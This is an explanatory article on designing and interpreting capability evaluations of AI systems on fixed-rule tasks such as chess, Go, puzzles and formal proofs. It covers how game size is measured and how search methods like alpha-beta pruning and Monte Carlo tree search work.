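# Designing capability evaluations for rule-bound tasks with very large state spaces

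## What it means to test an AI system on a task with fixed rules

A rule-bound task has rules that fix exactly which moves are legal and what counts as success. Chess, Go and Sudoku are rule-bound, and so is writing a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check. Running a company is not, because people can disagree about whether a decision worked.

Computer scientists have long tested machines on tasks with fixed rules. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) traces the link between chess and machine intelligence to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how complex chess is and described what a chess-playing machine would look like. Programs have since beaten the best human players at chess and Go. Evaluators now give the same games to language models, which learn mainly from text and can answer questions on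 almost anything, to try to find out how well these models plan and reason. The scores are easy to obtain but hard to interpret, since a program may win at chess by reasoning well about many things or because its makers trained it only on chess.

### The parts of a rule-bound task

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show all the parts of a game. Lecture slides on game-playing from UC Irvine list them as an initial state, the player whose turn it is, the legal moves, the result of each move, a test for whether the game is over, and a number for the outcome.

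A state, or position, is one complete situation, including everything that decides which moves are legal. In tic-tac-toe, that is the content of the nine squares, since counting the marks shows whose turn it is. The initial state is the empty grid. A legal move marks an empty square, so the first player has nine moves and the second has eight. The transition rule turns a state and a move into the next state. In tic-tac-toe, the chosen square now holds the mark and the turn passes to the other player. The game ends when one player has three marks in a line, which can happen on the fifth mark at the earliest, or when the grid is full. The winner scores +1, the loser scores −1, and both players score 0 in a draw. In symbols, a task consists of a start state, a set of legal moves A(s) for each state s, a rule T(s, a) that gives the state after move a, a set of final states, and a score u for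 each final state.

The state of a chess game includes more than the positions of the pieces. Whether a player may castle depends on whether the king or the rook has moved, and a pawn can make an en passant capture only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares. Forsyth-Edwards Notation, the usual way of writing a chess position as one line of text, records both facts. It leaves out the game's earlier positions, which a player needs to claim a draw by repetition.

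The rules of a game determine which moves are legal and who has won, but not which moves are good. A computer can find good moves in tic-tac-toe by trying every continuation to the end. Chess has far too many continuations for that, so a test on chess measures how well a system chooses moves without an exhaustive search.

### Games, puzzles and proofs

Chess and Go are two-player games with no hidden information and no element of chance. They are also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which presents a software library of games for research on learning systems, puts them in the same class as Breakthrough, a game in which each player races to get a pawn to the far side of the board. Every position in such a game has a definite result under perfect play, even if nobody has computed it.

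Dice and hidden cards change what a good move is. In backgammon, players roll dice but can see the whole position, while in poker they cannot see each other's cards. *OpenSpiel* describes a game by its histories, the full sequences of moves and chance events, and groups together those that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each group contains a single history in chess, but in poker it contains one for every hand the opponent might have. Rock-paper-scissors is like poker in this respect, because choosing at the same time is equivalent to one player choosing first and hiding the choice. Players can avoid being exploited in that game only by choosing among the three moves at random, so no single move is correct.

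Luck also makes the results less clear. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform where language models play each other. They ran 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands for each pair of models. They dealt every sequence of hands twice, with the seats swapped, so that each model played both sides of the same cards.

Puzzles have one player, so all of the difficulty comes from the puzzle itself rather than from an opponent. In Sudoku, the state is a partly filled grid, a legal move adds a digit that doesn't already appear in its row, column or box, and the puzzle ends when the grid is full. A less familiar case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize foundation. The rules of each game are exact and involve no chance, but the player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by acting.

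Formal proof has the same parts as a game. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that software can check. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes how Lean turns a theorem into an initial state that holds the assumptions and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a command that transforms this state. For example, if the goal is to show that two statements both hold, one tactic replaces it with two goals, one for each statement. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then confirms that the result is a valid proof of the original theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds that every tactic Lean accepts without an error is a sound step of reasoning, even if it does nothing to finish the proof, just as a legal move in a game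 may not be a good one. Proof differs from chess in a way that matters for testing, because many tactics accept any expression as an argument and the number of possible moves is therefore infinite.

### The systems that evaluators test

An engine is a program built to play one game or a small family of games. Chess engines search by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. They judge the positions they reach with an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position is. In older engines, people wrote this function by hand. It might, for instance, count the pieces and add points for a safe king.

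Self-play replaced the handwritten rule with a neural network that learns from games the system plays against itself. For each position, the network typically gives a policy, which rates how promising each move looks, and an estimate of who will win. Search can build on both, though a good network needs surprisingly little of it. Bhaskar and colleagues took a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open chess project, that plays close to superhuman chess with no search at all. It has 240 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. The distinction between engines and networks no longer holds either, since Stockfish, a leading traditional engine, has replaced its handwritten evaluation with a neural one.

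Developers train general language models on a vast body of text, then teach them to follow instructions and work through problems. To have a model play a game, software called a harness sends it the position as text, reads the move in its reply, and checks that the move is legal. In the chess games on Game Arena, the model receives no list of legal moves and loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move four times in a row.

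These models play much worse than the specialised programs. In August 2025 Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, said that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Fourteen months later Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on the scale of the chess website Lichess. The median holder of the FIDE Master title, two steps below Grandmaster, is rated 2470 on that scale. The estimates are rough because they rest on 32 games per model, but a gap of more than 250 points leaves little doubt that both models are weaker than a strong human amateur.

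Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a program had won a match against a reigning champion under tournament rules. Deep Blue combined search with a handwritten evaluation function. That approach was not enough for Go, and it took almost two more decades before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi from self-play alone. Public matches between language models began in August 2025, when eight of them played a knockout chess tournament on Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, as Chess.com reported in *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. Early in 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a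 party game that involves bluffing and accusation.

### Why evaluators like these tasks

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions. Once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly, the test no longer distinguishes between those models. The questions may also end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. The usual alternative is to have people or other language models judge the answers, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that such judges apply uneven standards and favor long answers and flattery. These problems don't affect a checkmate, because the rules of chess determine whether one has occurred.

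When the opponent is another model, difficulty rises automatically as the models improve. Evaluators can also generate new situations whenever they need them. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions that appear in no other source. Epoch AI had a program play six random moves for each side and then let the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then picked out positions where exactly one move was best and the weaker player had missed it. Epoch AI discarded positions where the answer was just to take an undefended piece. Every five games yielded about one usable puzzle, at very little cost, and the same program can produce harder ones.

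Exact scoring still has limits. The rules of chess determine who won a game but not the best move in the middle of one, and Epoch AI's answer key is Stockfish's estimate of that move. The estimate is far better than any human's, but it can still be wrong. Scoring each item exactly also doesn't remove the noise in a small sample. When Epoch AI gave 20 of its puzzles to each of five human players, one with an official rating of 2035 solved 75% and one rated 2265 solved only 50%. Chance alone commonly moves a score on 20 puzzles by about ten percentage points, so the weaker player may just have been lucky.

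### How the scores mislead

Memorisation is the obvious worry. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that games are too complex for it, and for most of a chess game they are right, because play soon reaches positions that no one has published. Memorisation is more plausible in the opening. When they could choose, all the models on Game Arena favoured the Sicilian Defence. The Spectator Australia wrote of the 2025 final that the models' openings often made sense, "presumably because it is regurgitated", and that the serious errors came later. This fits Stockfish's evaluations of the Game Arena games, in which the models stayed roughly level at first and drew apart in the middle of the game. It is not proof of memorisation, because standard openings are level by design and any two sensible players would look equal there. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran a second competition in which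 each game began from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking came out much the same. So the ranking does not depend on a single memorised opening, although models will have read about the popular openings too.

Specialised training is a bigger problem than memorised positions, and testing on fresh positions does not prevent it. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting the Leela chess network to a small general-purpose language model, then training the combined system in several rounds to choose moves and explain them in English. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, close to the median Grandmaster's 2730. That rating predicts that QUEEN would score about 97% against GPT-5.6-Sol, although QUEEN is roughly a thousand times smaller.

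QUEEN's stronger play doesn't make it the better reasoner, since much of its strength comes from the chess network inside it. An early version was rated 1782. When the researchers replaced the network with a written list of the pieces, the rating fell to 514, the same rating they gave a model that had lost all 32 of its games. QUEEN also explained its moves less well than GPT-5.6-Sol. Acting as judge, GPT-5.6-Sol gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and itself 3.61. It may favour its own prose, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro well above QUEEN.

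### Three claims that a score might support

The modest claim is that the system plays this game well. Results against opponents of known strength can establish this, however the system acquired its skill. QUEEN, for example, plays chess well. The claim should include the conditions of the test. A language model's rating on Game Arena reflects how well it keeps track of the board as well as how well it chooses moves, because it can lose the game by making illegal moves.

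A stronger claim is that the system can learn games of this kind. Testing that claim requires games that nobody prepared the system to play. AlphaZero supports a version of it, since one training method mastered three games. However, the general ability belonged to the method, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go. For a language model, the natural question is whether it can learn a new game during the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Someone who saw only the first score might have credited the model with an ability that came from the people who wrote the harness.

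Scores on unfamiliar games have since risen sharply. The best model in the March report scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 without special help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a plain harness that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. These results are strong evidence that a general model can learn small games with fixed rules, but the gap between the two scores shows that the test partly measures the harness.

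The most ambitious claim is that the system reasons well in general. Evaluators disagree about how much games can show about this. Google described games in its launch post as a robust signal of general problem-solving intelligence. Epoch AI thinks its chess puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning, but it rates the broader significance of chess as "low". ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent even with a score of 99.9%, because its games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not.

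Game Arena's results count against Google's interpretation. Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models at chess but eighth of ten at poker, where it lost money. GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess. If one general ability drove both results, the two rankings should be more alike. But differences in training could also have produced the mismatch, and the game records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

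A poor score is just as hard to interpret. Most people who reason well play chess badly because they have never studied it, and a language model that loses to a club player may also reason well but not have learned much chess. A win or a loss at chess alone is weak evidence of how well a model reasons in general, which is usually what people care about most.

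## How the size of a game or puzzle is measured

The size of a game can mean the number of possible positions or the number of possible lines of play. Chess has fewer than 10^45 positions but is usually estimated to have about 10^123 lines of play. The number of positions determines whether a system could store an answer for each one, while the number of lines determines how far it can look ahead.

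### Counting positions

The state-space complexity of a game is the number of different positions that legal play can reach from the start. Allis (1994) calculated it for tic-tac-toe in the doctoral thesis *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 possible grids. Players take turns, so a legal grid has equal numbers of crosses and noughts, or one extra cross, which leaves 6,046. Allis then removed the grids in which a player had moved after losing, and 5,478 remained.

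Some of those 5,478 positions are rotations or reflections of one another. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that leaves it in place, and treating all eight versions as one position cuts the total to 765. That is more than an eighth of 5,478 because some positions, such as the empty grid, look the same after a rotation or reflection.

For larger games, researchers often have to estimate the number of legal positions. Allis tested a sampling method on tic-tac-toe, where he could check the result. He drew 1,000 grids at random from the 19,683 possible, multiplied the share that were legal by 19,683, and repeated this ten times. The estimates ranged from 4,920 to 5,983 and averaged 5,479.

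The same method works for chess, but only if legal positions are common enough in the set being sampled. If each of the 64 squares could hold any piece or none, there would be 13^64 arrangements, about 2 × 10^71. Fewer than one in 10^26 of these is legal, so a sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain no legal positions. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes how a group of programmers instead constructed a set of 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that is certain to include every legal position, and drew two million from it at random. For each one, they found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. About one in eighteen was legal, which gives 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error of about 0.6%. Allis correctly thought that 10^43, a figure other researchers used, was too low, but his own guess of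 10^50 was about 200,000 times too high.

Legality is simpler to define in Go, where every connected group of stones of one colour must touch at least one empty point. About 1.2% of the 3^361 ways to fill a 19×19 board pass this test. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number, which has 171 digits and is about 2.08 × 10^170. The program used to count them fills the board point by point and records only the colours along the edge of the filled part, which groups there still lack an empty point, and which of those groups connect. Two partly filled boards with the same record have the same legal completions, so the program merges them and adds their totals. At the most demanding step it distinguished about 360 billion records. The calculation took more than 250,000 processor-hours.

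An evaluator can use the number of positions in a game to judge whether a system could look up its moves. Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions, and a table with one byte for each would fit on a large hard disk. In 1994, Allis put the practical limit for working through every position of a game at about 10^11 positions. Hsu (2013) put it at about 10^13 in the lecture slides *Games solved*. Chess exceeds both limits by so much that no one could build a table of the whole game.

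### Counting lines of play

A game tree is a diagram that starts from one position and shows every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on. A ply is a single move by one player, the branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, and the leaves are the end points of the tree.

Allis defined game-tree complexity as the number of leaves in the smallest full-width tree needed to determine the result. A full-width tree includes every legal move down to the depth it reaches. In his example, White has 30 legal moves in a chess position, and Black has 20 replies to each, at least one of which is checkmate. Looking two plies ahead is enough to show that Black wins, and the tree has 30 × 20 = 600 leaves.

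In tic-tac-toe, the number of legal moves falls by one at each ply, from nine to one. This gives 9! = 362,880 sequences, which is Allis's estimate of the game-tree complexity. This is an upper bound on the number of possible games because it includes sequences that continue after someone has won. If play stops when someone wins, there are 255,168 possible games.

Sequences far outnumber positions because different move orders lead to the same position. A full grid holds five crosses and four noughts, which can be arranged in 126 ways. The crosses can be placed in 5! = 120 orders and the noughts in 4! = 24, so 2,880 sequences end in each full grid, and 126 × 2,880 is again 362,880. Captures widen the gap because they reopen squares that players have already used. On a 2×2 board, Go has 57 legal positions but 386,356,909,593 possible games, according to Tromp and Farnebäck.

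The full game tree for chess is too large to count directly, so Allis estimated its size by raising the branching factor to the power of the game length. With 35 legal moves per position and games of 80 plies, this gives 35^80, or about 10^123. For Go he used 250 moves and 150 plies, which gives about 10^360.

These estimates are crude, and small changes in the inputs have large effects. Using 31 legal moves per position, the average across 2.5 million recorded chess games, lowers the estimate to about 10^119. Allis's definition also depends on how deep a tree must go to settle the result, which nobody knows for chess or Go, so he used the length of an average game instead.

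For Go, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed game length. Jasiek (2016), in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, objected that real games have lasted about 450 moves, which would turn 250^150 into 250^450, or about 10^1079. Tromp replied that perfect play probably doesn't depend on games longer than 361 moves and that players have at most 200 choices on average, which gives 200^361, or about 10^831. Jasiek wasn't convinced, because he had seen too many surprising sequences in Go, and neither of them can show that he is right.

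The number of games that the rules allow is another quantity. The strictest rules of Go forbid only the repetition of an earlier whole-board position, so two cooperating players can fill and empty parts of the board for an extremely long time. Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, constructed such games and showed that there are more than 10^(10^100) of them, compared with a common estimate of 10^800 for normal games. A figure for the number of Go games is therefore hard to interpret without its assumptions.

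### Counting what a proof needs

In Allis's chess example, the smallest proof that Black wins has 30 of the 600 leaves. It must cover all 30 of White's moves, since White could play any of them, but it needs only one mating reply to each. The decision complexity is therefore 30, the number of leaves in the smallest tree that proves the result, whether or not that tree is full-width.

A proof that one player wins must include one good move at each of that player's turns and every legal move at each of the opponent's. Only half of the plies branch, which halves the exponent in the number of lines and makes the saving very large in long games. By this reasoning, the 10^123 lines of chess fall to about 10^62, and Tromp's estimate for Go falls from 200^361 to 200^181. Proving a draw takes about twice as much work, because the proof must show that neither player can force a win.

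Decision complexity is not useful for puzzles, because the solver makes every choice. One correct sequence of moves proves that a solution exists, so the smallest decision tree has one leaf. Puzzles can still be measured by counting positions. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, has 3^n positions with n discs, since each disc can be on any peg. Both counts are hard to apply to formal proof, because a state can have infinitely many legal moves.

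### How difficulty grows with the board

Computational complexity describes how quickly the work of finding perfect play grows as the board gets larger. It applies to a family of games, such as chess on an n×n board, rather than to ordinary chess, which a finite but gigantic lookup table would solve.

Chess without the fifty-move drawing rule and Go with its basic rule against immediately retaking a stone are EXPTIME-complete, so every correct method takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the board size. Othello and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, are PSPACE-complete. They can be solved with memory that grows only as a power of the board size, but no known method has a running time that grows that slowly. Sudoku on larger grids is NP-complete, so a finished grid is quick to check, but nobody has found a quick way to complete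 every solvable one.

These results are useful for puzzles that come in adjustable sizes, but they have little bearing on a test with ordinary chess positions because they describe the worst case as the board grows.

### Estimates for some well-known games

Published figures for different games vary a great deal in quality. Some are exact counts, and others multiply two guesses.

| Game | Positions | Game-tree complexity | Sources | How reliable |
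|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 | Allis | Positions calculated; tree a deliberately low guess |
| Awari | 8.9 × 10^11 | 10^32 | Müller; Allis | Positions exact; tree rough |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 10^21 | Tromp and Farnebäck; Allis | Positions exact; tree rough |
| Checkers (8×8) | 10^18 | 10^31 | Allis | Both rough; other estimates of positions reach 10^20 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | Allis | Positions sampled; tree rough |
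| Qubic | 10^30 | 10^34 | Allis | Positions an upper limit; tree rough |
| Go-moku (15×15) | 10^105 | 10^70 | Allis | Positions an upper limit; tree rough |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 10^123 | Tromp; Allis | Positions sampled, within 0.6%; tree rough |
| Go (19×19) | 2.08 × 10^170 | 10^360 | Tromp and Farnebäck; Allis | Positions exact; tree very rough |
| No-limit Texas hold'em, two players | 10^161 decision points | no standard figure | Commonly quoted estimate | Depends on the stakes and the number of chips |
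| Stratego | 10^115 | 10^535 | Commonly quoted estimate | Both rough |

Awari is a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Qubic is tic-tac-toe in a 4×4×4 cube, and in go-moku the players try to get five stones in a row. The exact count for awari comes from *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023), a talk on progress in solving games. Allis gave the upper limit for go-moku as 3^225 and wrote it as 10^105, a figure that is often repeated, but 3^225 is about 10^107.

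The poker figure counts decision points, each of which groups all the states that the player to move can't tell apart, whereas the chess figure counts positions. For the simpler limit version of poker, which fixes the size of bets, Müller gives about 3 × 10^14 decision points. The number of full states is about a thousand times higher, because in the last betting round the opponent may hold any of the 990 pairs that the 45 unseen cards can form. Stratego players also can't see the ranks of the opposing pieces. Comparing either game with chess by size alone therefore understates how different the tasks are.

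### Which games computers can solve

Solving a game means proving its result under perfect play. van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) compared the games solved by then and concluded that decision complexity matters more than state-space complexity. Hsu's slides on the article define decision complexity the same way Allis defines game-tree complexity, so the two terms may refer to the same measure.

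Van den Herik and colleagues also matched methods to games. Brute force suits games with few positions. A program can start from the final positions, work backwards and store the result of every position it reaches, so the amount of computation depends on the number of positions rather than the number of lines of play. Ralph Gasser's program solved the middle and end of nine men's morris this way, although the game has at least 10^50 lines. Methods based on knowledge of the game suit games with a small tree. In go-moku, a player who threatens to complete five in a row forces the opponent to block. A program that follows only such threats can skip nearly all other moves, so the game's 10^105 positions are little obstacle. Hsu's slides describe games with many positions and a large tree as "currently unsolvable by any method". Van den Herik and colleagues also found that a strong advantage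 for the first player makes a game easier to solve, because that player can keep making threats.

In *Solving games*, Heule and Rothkrantz objected that the two sizes don't explain which games researchers solved first. Qubic was solved in 1980, more than twenty years before awari, although Qubic is larger by both measures. Heule and Rothkrantz proposed using solution size instead, which is the number of positions for which a proof must store a move. It was 2,929 for Qubic and about 8.9 × 10^11 for awari.

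Othello strengthens their objection. It is smaller than go-moku on both measures, but Allis solved go-moku in 1992 and Othello was not solved until 2023. Allis had already given a likely reason. Go-moku can end suddenly, which makes threats powerful, whereas a game of Othello nearly always continues until the board is almost full. Solution size fits the record better than either standard measure, but it is of little use for prediction because it is unknown until a solution is found.

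### Solving a game and playing it well

Othello also shows that a game can be much harder to solve than to play well. According to Allis, programs have played it at the level of the human world champion since 1980, but it was solved only 43 years later. Müller explains that a strong player can consider only a few promising moves for each side, while a solver must consider every move for the losing side, however silly. The solver therefore has to deal with a vast number of positions that no sensible game would reach.

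A proof can also show who wins a game without showing how. In 1949 the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player wins at Hex on a board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. The proof doesn't identify any good move after the opening. A game therefore doesn't have to be solved to be used as a test of playing strength, and its solution may not help anyone play it.

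### Why size alone does not make a game hard

Articles about Go often point out, correctly, that it has more positions than the universe has atoms (about 10^80), but Irpan (2016) objects to using this comparison as a measure of difficulty. His counterexample is a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and a player who can't move loses. However large the pile, a player who faces a multiple of three loses against good play, because the opponent can always reply so that the two turns together remove three stones. In every other position, the player to move wins by leaving a multiple of three.

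The pile can be any size. With 10^170 stones, the game has about as many positions as Go and a far larger game tree, but a child could play it perfectly. The digits of 10^170 add up to 1, so dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and the winning move is to take one stone. The better-known game of Nim also has a short winning rule.

Irpan argues that difficulty depends on how much you can learn about other positions from one. The stone game has only three kinds of position, one for each remainder. Chess has no such rule, but counting the pieces on each side gives a useful idea of who is ahead in most positions. Go has nothing as simple, since moving a single stone can change who is winning. In Irpan's view, this is why Go was harder for computers, and chess with 10^120 positions would be about as hard as chess with 10^43.

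Tromp, who did more than anyone to count Go positions, also sees little connection between their number and the game's difficulty. When Jasiek asked in a discussion of the result whether it gave a useful clue to how hard Go is to solve, Tromp answered "No clue, literally" (Tromp, 2016, *Number of Go positions computed at last*). The history of Go programs fits Irpan's explanation too. Allis reported in 1994 that a beginner with a few hundred games of experience could beat the best programs, and he blamed their poor knowledge of board patterns.

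However, Irpan's account leaves out the branching factor, a kind of size that does matter. A program that examines every line, up to a billion of them, can look almost six plies ahead in chess, which has about 35 moves per position, but fewer than four in Go, which has about 250. Allis thought looking ahead let chess programs make up for much of the knowledge they lacked, and Go programs could do far less of it.

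## How search copes with large game trees

A chess program that looks six plies ahead reaches about 1.8 billion positions at that depth and has to choose one move. The standard method is minimax, which assumes that each player will pick whatever is best for them. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) give a small example in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, with two players called Max and Min. Max has two moves, B and C, and Min has two replies to each. An evaluation function scores the resulting positions −5 and 2 after B, and 3 and 1 after C, where high scores are good for Max. Min would answer B with the reply that scores −5 and C with the reply that scores 1, so Max should play C. The position that scores 3 doesn't affect the choice, because Min will never allow it.

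In a deeper tree, the program works upwards from the end points in the same way, taking the highest score at each of Max's turns and the lowest at each of Min's. If every line runs to the end of the game, the answer is exact. If the program has to stop earlier, it treats the evaluation function's estimates as true results, and errors in those estimates can affect the scores higher in the tree.

### Alpha-beta pruning

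Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program looks at C first and finds it is worth 1. It then turns to B, and the first reply it examines scores −5. Min can hold Max to −5 or less after B, which is worse than C, so the program can skip the other reply. The method is named after two numbers the program updates as it searches, alpha (the score Max can already guarantee) and beta (the score Min can already hold Max to).

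The saving depends on the search order. If the program starts with B, it has to examine all four positions, because knowing that B is worth −5 doesn't rule out anything after C.

Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, studied the best case, in which the program always tries the best move first. With b legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, it then examines

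b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end points, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The formula adds up two proofs, each of which, like a proof that one player wins, needs only one good move at each of one player's turns. Proving that the chosen move is worth at least its score takes b^⌊d/2⌋ end points, because only Min's moves branch. Proving that Max has nothing better takes b^⌈d/2⌉, because only Max's do. Both proofs include the line in which both sides play their best moves, so the formula subtracts one. In the small example, it gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, the number of positions examined when C comes first.

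| | Chess (35 moves) | Go (250 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| End points at 6 plies, full tree | 1.8 billion | 2.4 × 10^14 |
| End points at 6 plies, best case | 85,749 | 31 million |
| Depth of a billion evaluations, full tree | just under 6 plies | just under 4 plies |
| Depth of a billion evaluations, best case | roughly 11 plies | roughly 7 plies |

Pruning nearly doubles the search depth in both games, so Go programs still search much less deeply than chess programs. A Go program with perfect pruning searches only slightly deeper than a chess program with no pruning.

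### Guessing the best move first

Perfect ordering is impossible, since a program that always knew the best move would not need to search. Programs get fairly close with quick guesses. They often search to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. They also store the results for positions they have already examined, in case another order of moves leads to them again.

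A search program can also remember a move that refuted one line and try it early in neighbouring lines. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu reports that this alone made his program for the board game Arimaa tens or hundreds of times faster.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, shows how far this approach could go. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer that had 480 purpose-built chess chips and tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. In the longer searches of the match it averaged 126 million positions per second, and in three minutes it typically examined every line about 12 plies deep. Three minutes at that speed covers about 23 billion positions, which would not reach seven plies without pruning.

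Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. Its builders had noticed that strong human players calculate forcing lines, in which the opponent has only one or two sensible replies, to depths no machine could reach by searching every line. They gave up about two plies of general depth so that the machine could search these lines further, and estimated that some extensions reached 40 plies.

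Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a better evaluation function as well as better search. After losing the 1996 match, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Because the team changed both at once, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

### The horizon effect

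A program that searches to a fixed depth can make mistakes because of where it stops. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells his example, in which any human player can see that Black's pawns are going to capture a white bishop. An early program that searched three plies ahead could miss this if White had a threat that Black must answer, because the threat and the answer use up two plies and push the capture beyond the third. The program then evaluates the position as if the bishop were safe. It may even give up a pawn to make the threat, and still lose the bishop.

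The usual remedy is quiescence search, in which the program continues beyond the fixed depth until the position is quiet. In chess, following the captures is often enough, since the answer to a bad capture is usually another capture.

The program can then judge the quiet position by counting the pieces. The usual values are 1 for a pawn, slightly over 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and Wu considers them a moderately good guide throughout the game. This quick evaluation was good enough for alpha-beta search, and chess also has fairly few moves. Go had neither advantage, and *Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that the ideas that work for chess are "inadequate for go".

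### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can do without an evaluation function. In its original form, it judges a position by playing random games from it and counting how often each side wins. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It selects a path, starting from the current position and choosing a move at each turn by a formula, until it reaches a position that it has not visited before.
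2. It expands the tree by adding that position.
3. It simulates a game from there, with both sides playing random moves to the end.
4. It updates the visit count and the average result of every position on the path.

The program then plays the move with the best average, or in some versions the move with the most visits.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, set out the selection formula of the most common version, called UCT. At each turn, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of

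Q(a) + c × √(ln n / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far for the player making it, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, n is the number of visits to the current position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. Move X has won 60% of 60 tries, Y 50% of 30, and Z 40% of 10. With c = 1, the formula gives 0.88 for X, 0.89 for Y and 1.08 for Z, so the program tries Z again, although Z has the worst record. If it wins that game, Z's record improves from 4 wins in 10 to 5 in 11. With c = 0.4, the values are 0.71, 0.66 and 0.67, so the program chooses X instead. The constant determines how much of the search goes to moves that look poor, and a badly chosen value can waste most of the search.

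This method suited Go for two reasons. Random games provided the evaluation that nobody had managed to write, because the rules determine who won a finished game. The program also didn't have to examine all 250 moves equally. Baier explains in *Research Summary* that the tree grows mainly where the samples look promising, which allows the method to handle very large branching factors. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) credit UCT with the first program to play at master level on the small 9×9 board, several years before neural networks transformed Go programs.

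Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) that AlphaGo, which added neural networks to this tree search, examined orders of magnitude fewer positions than Deep Blue did in chess.

### Search traps

UCT had succeeded in other games, but attempts to repeat that success in chess failed. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the cause was what they call search traps. A player falls into a trap by making a move after which the opponent can force a win within a few plies. The level of the trap is the number of plies the opponent needs to force the win.

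One study checked positions from 200 grandmaster chess games for legal moves that led into a trap of level five or lower. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions had one. Such traps are rare or impossible in Go, because the player with more territory at the end wins and a single move seldom ends the game.

They then gave UCT chess positions that contained traps. UCT's scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the move into the trap should have scored close to −1. In a position with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the trap move −0.066 and its own preferred move −0.056, almost the same. Starting the search inside the trap didn't help much. UCT solved the level-3 trap quickly, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15 even after it had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed to find the forced win. It found the level-7 trap in some runs and missed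 it in others.

In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep, although the winning line was shallower. UCT's averaging also hides a forced win, because the opponent's one winning reply is mixed in with many harmless ones until the search concentrates on it. Minimax needs to find the winning reply only once.

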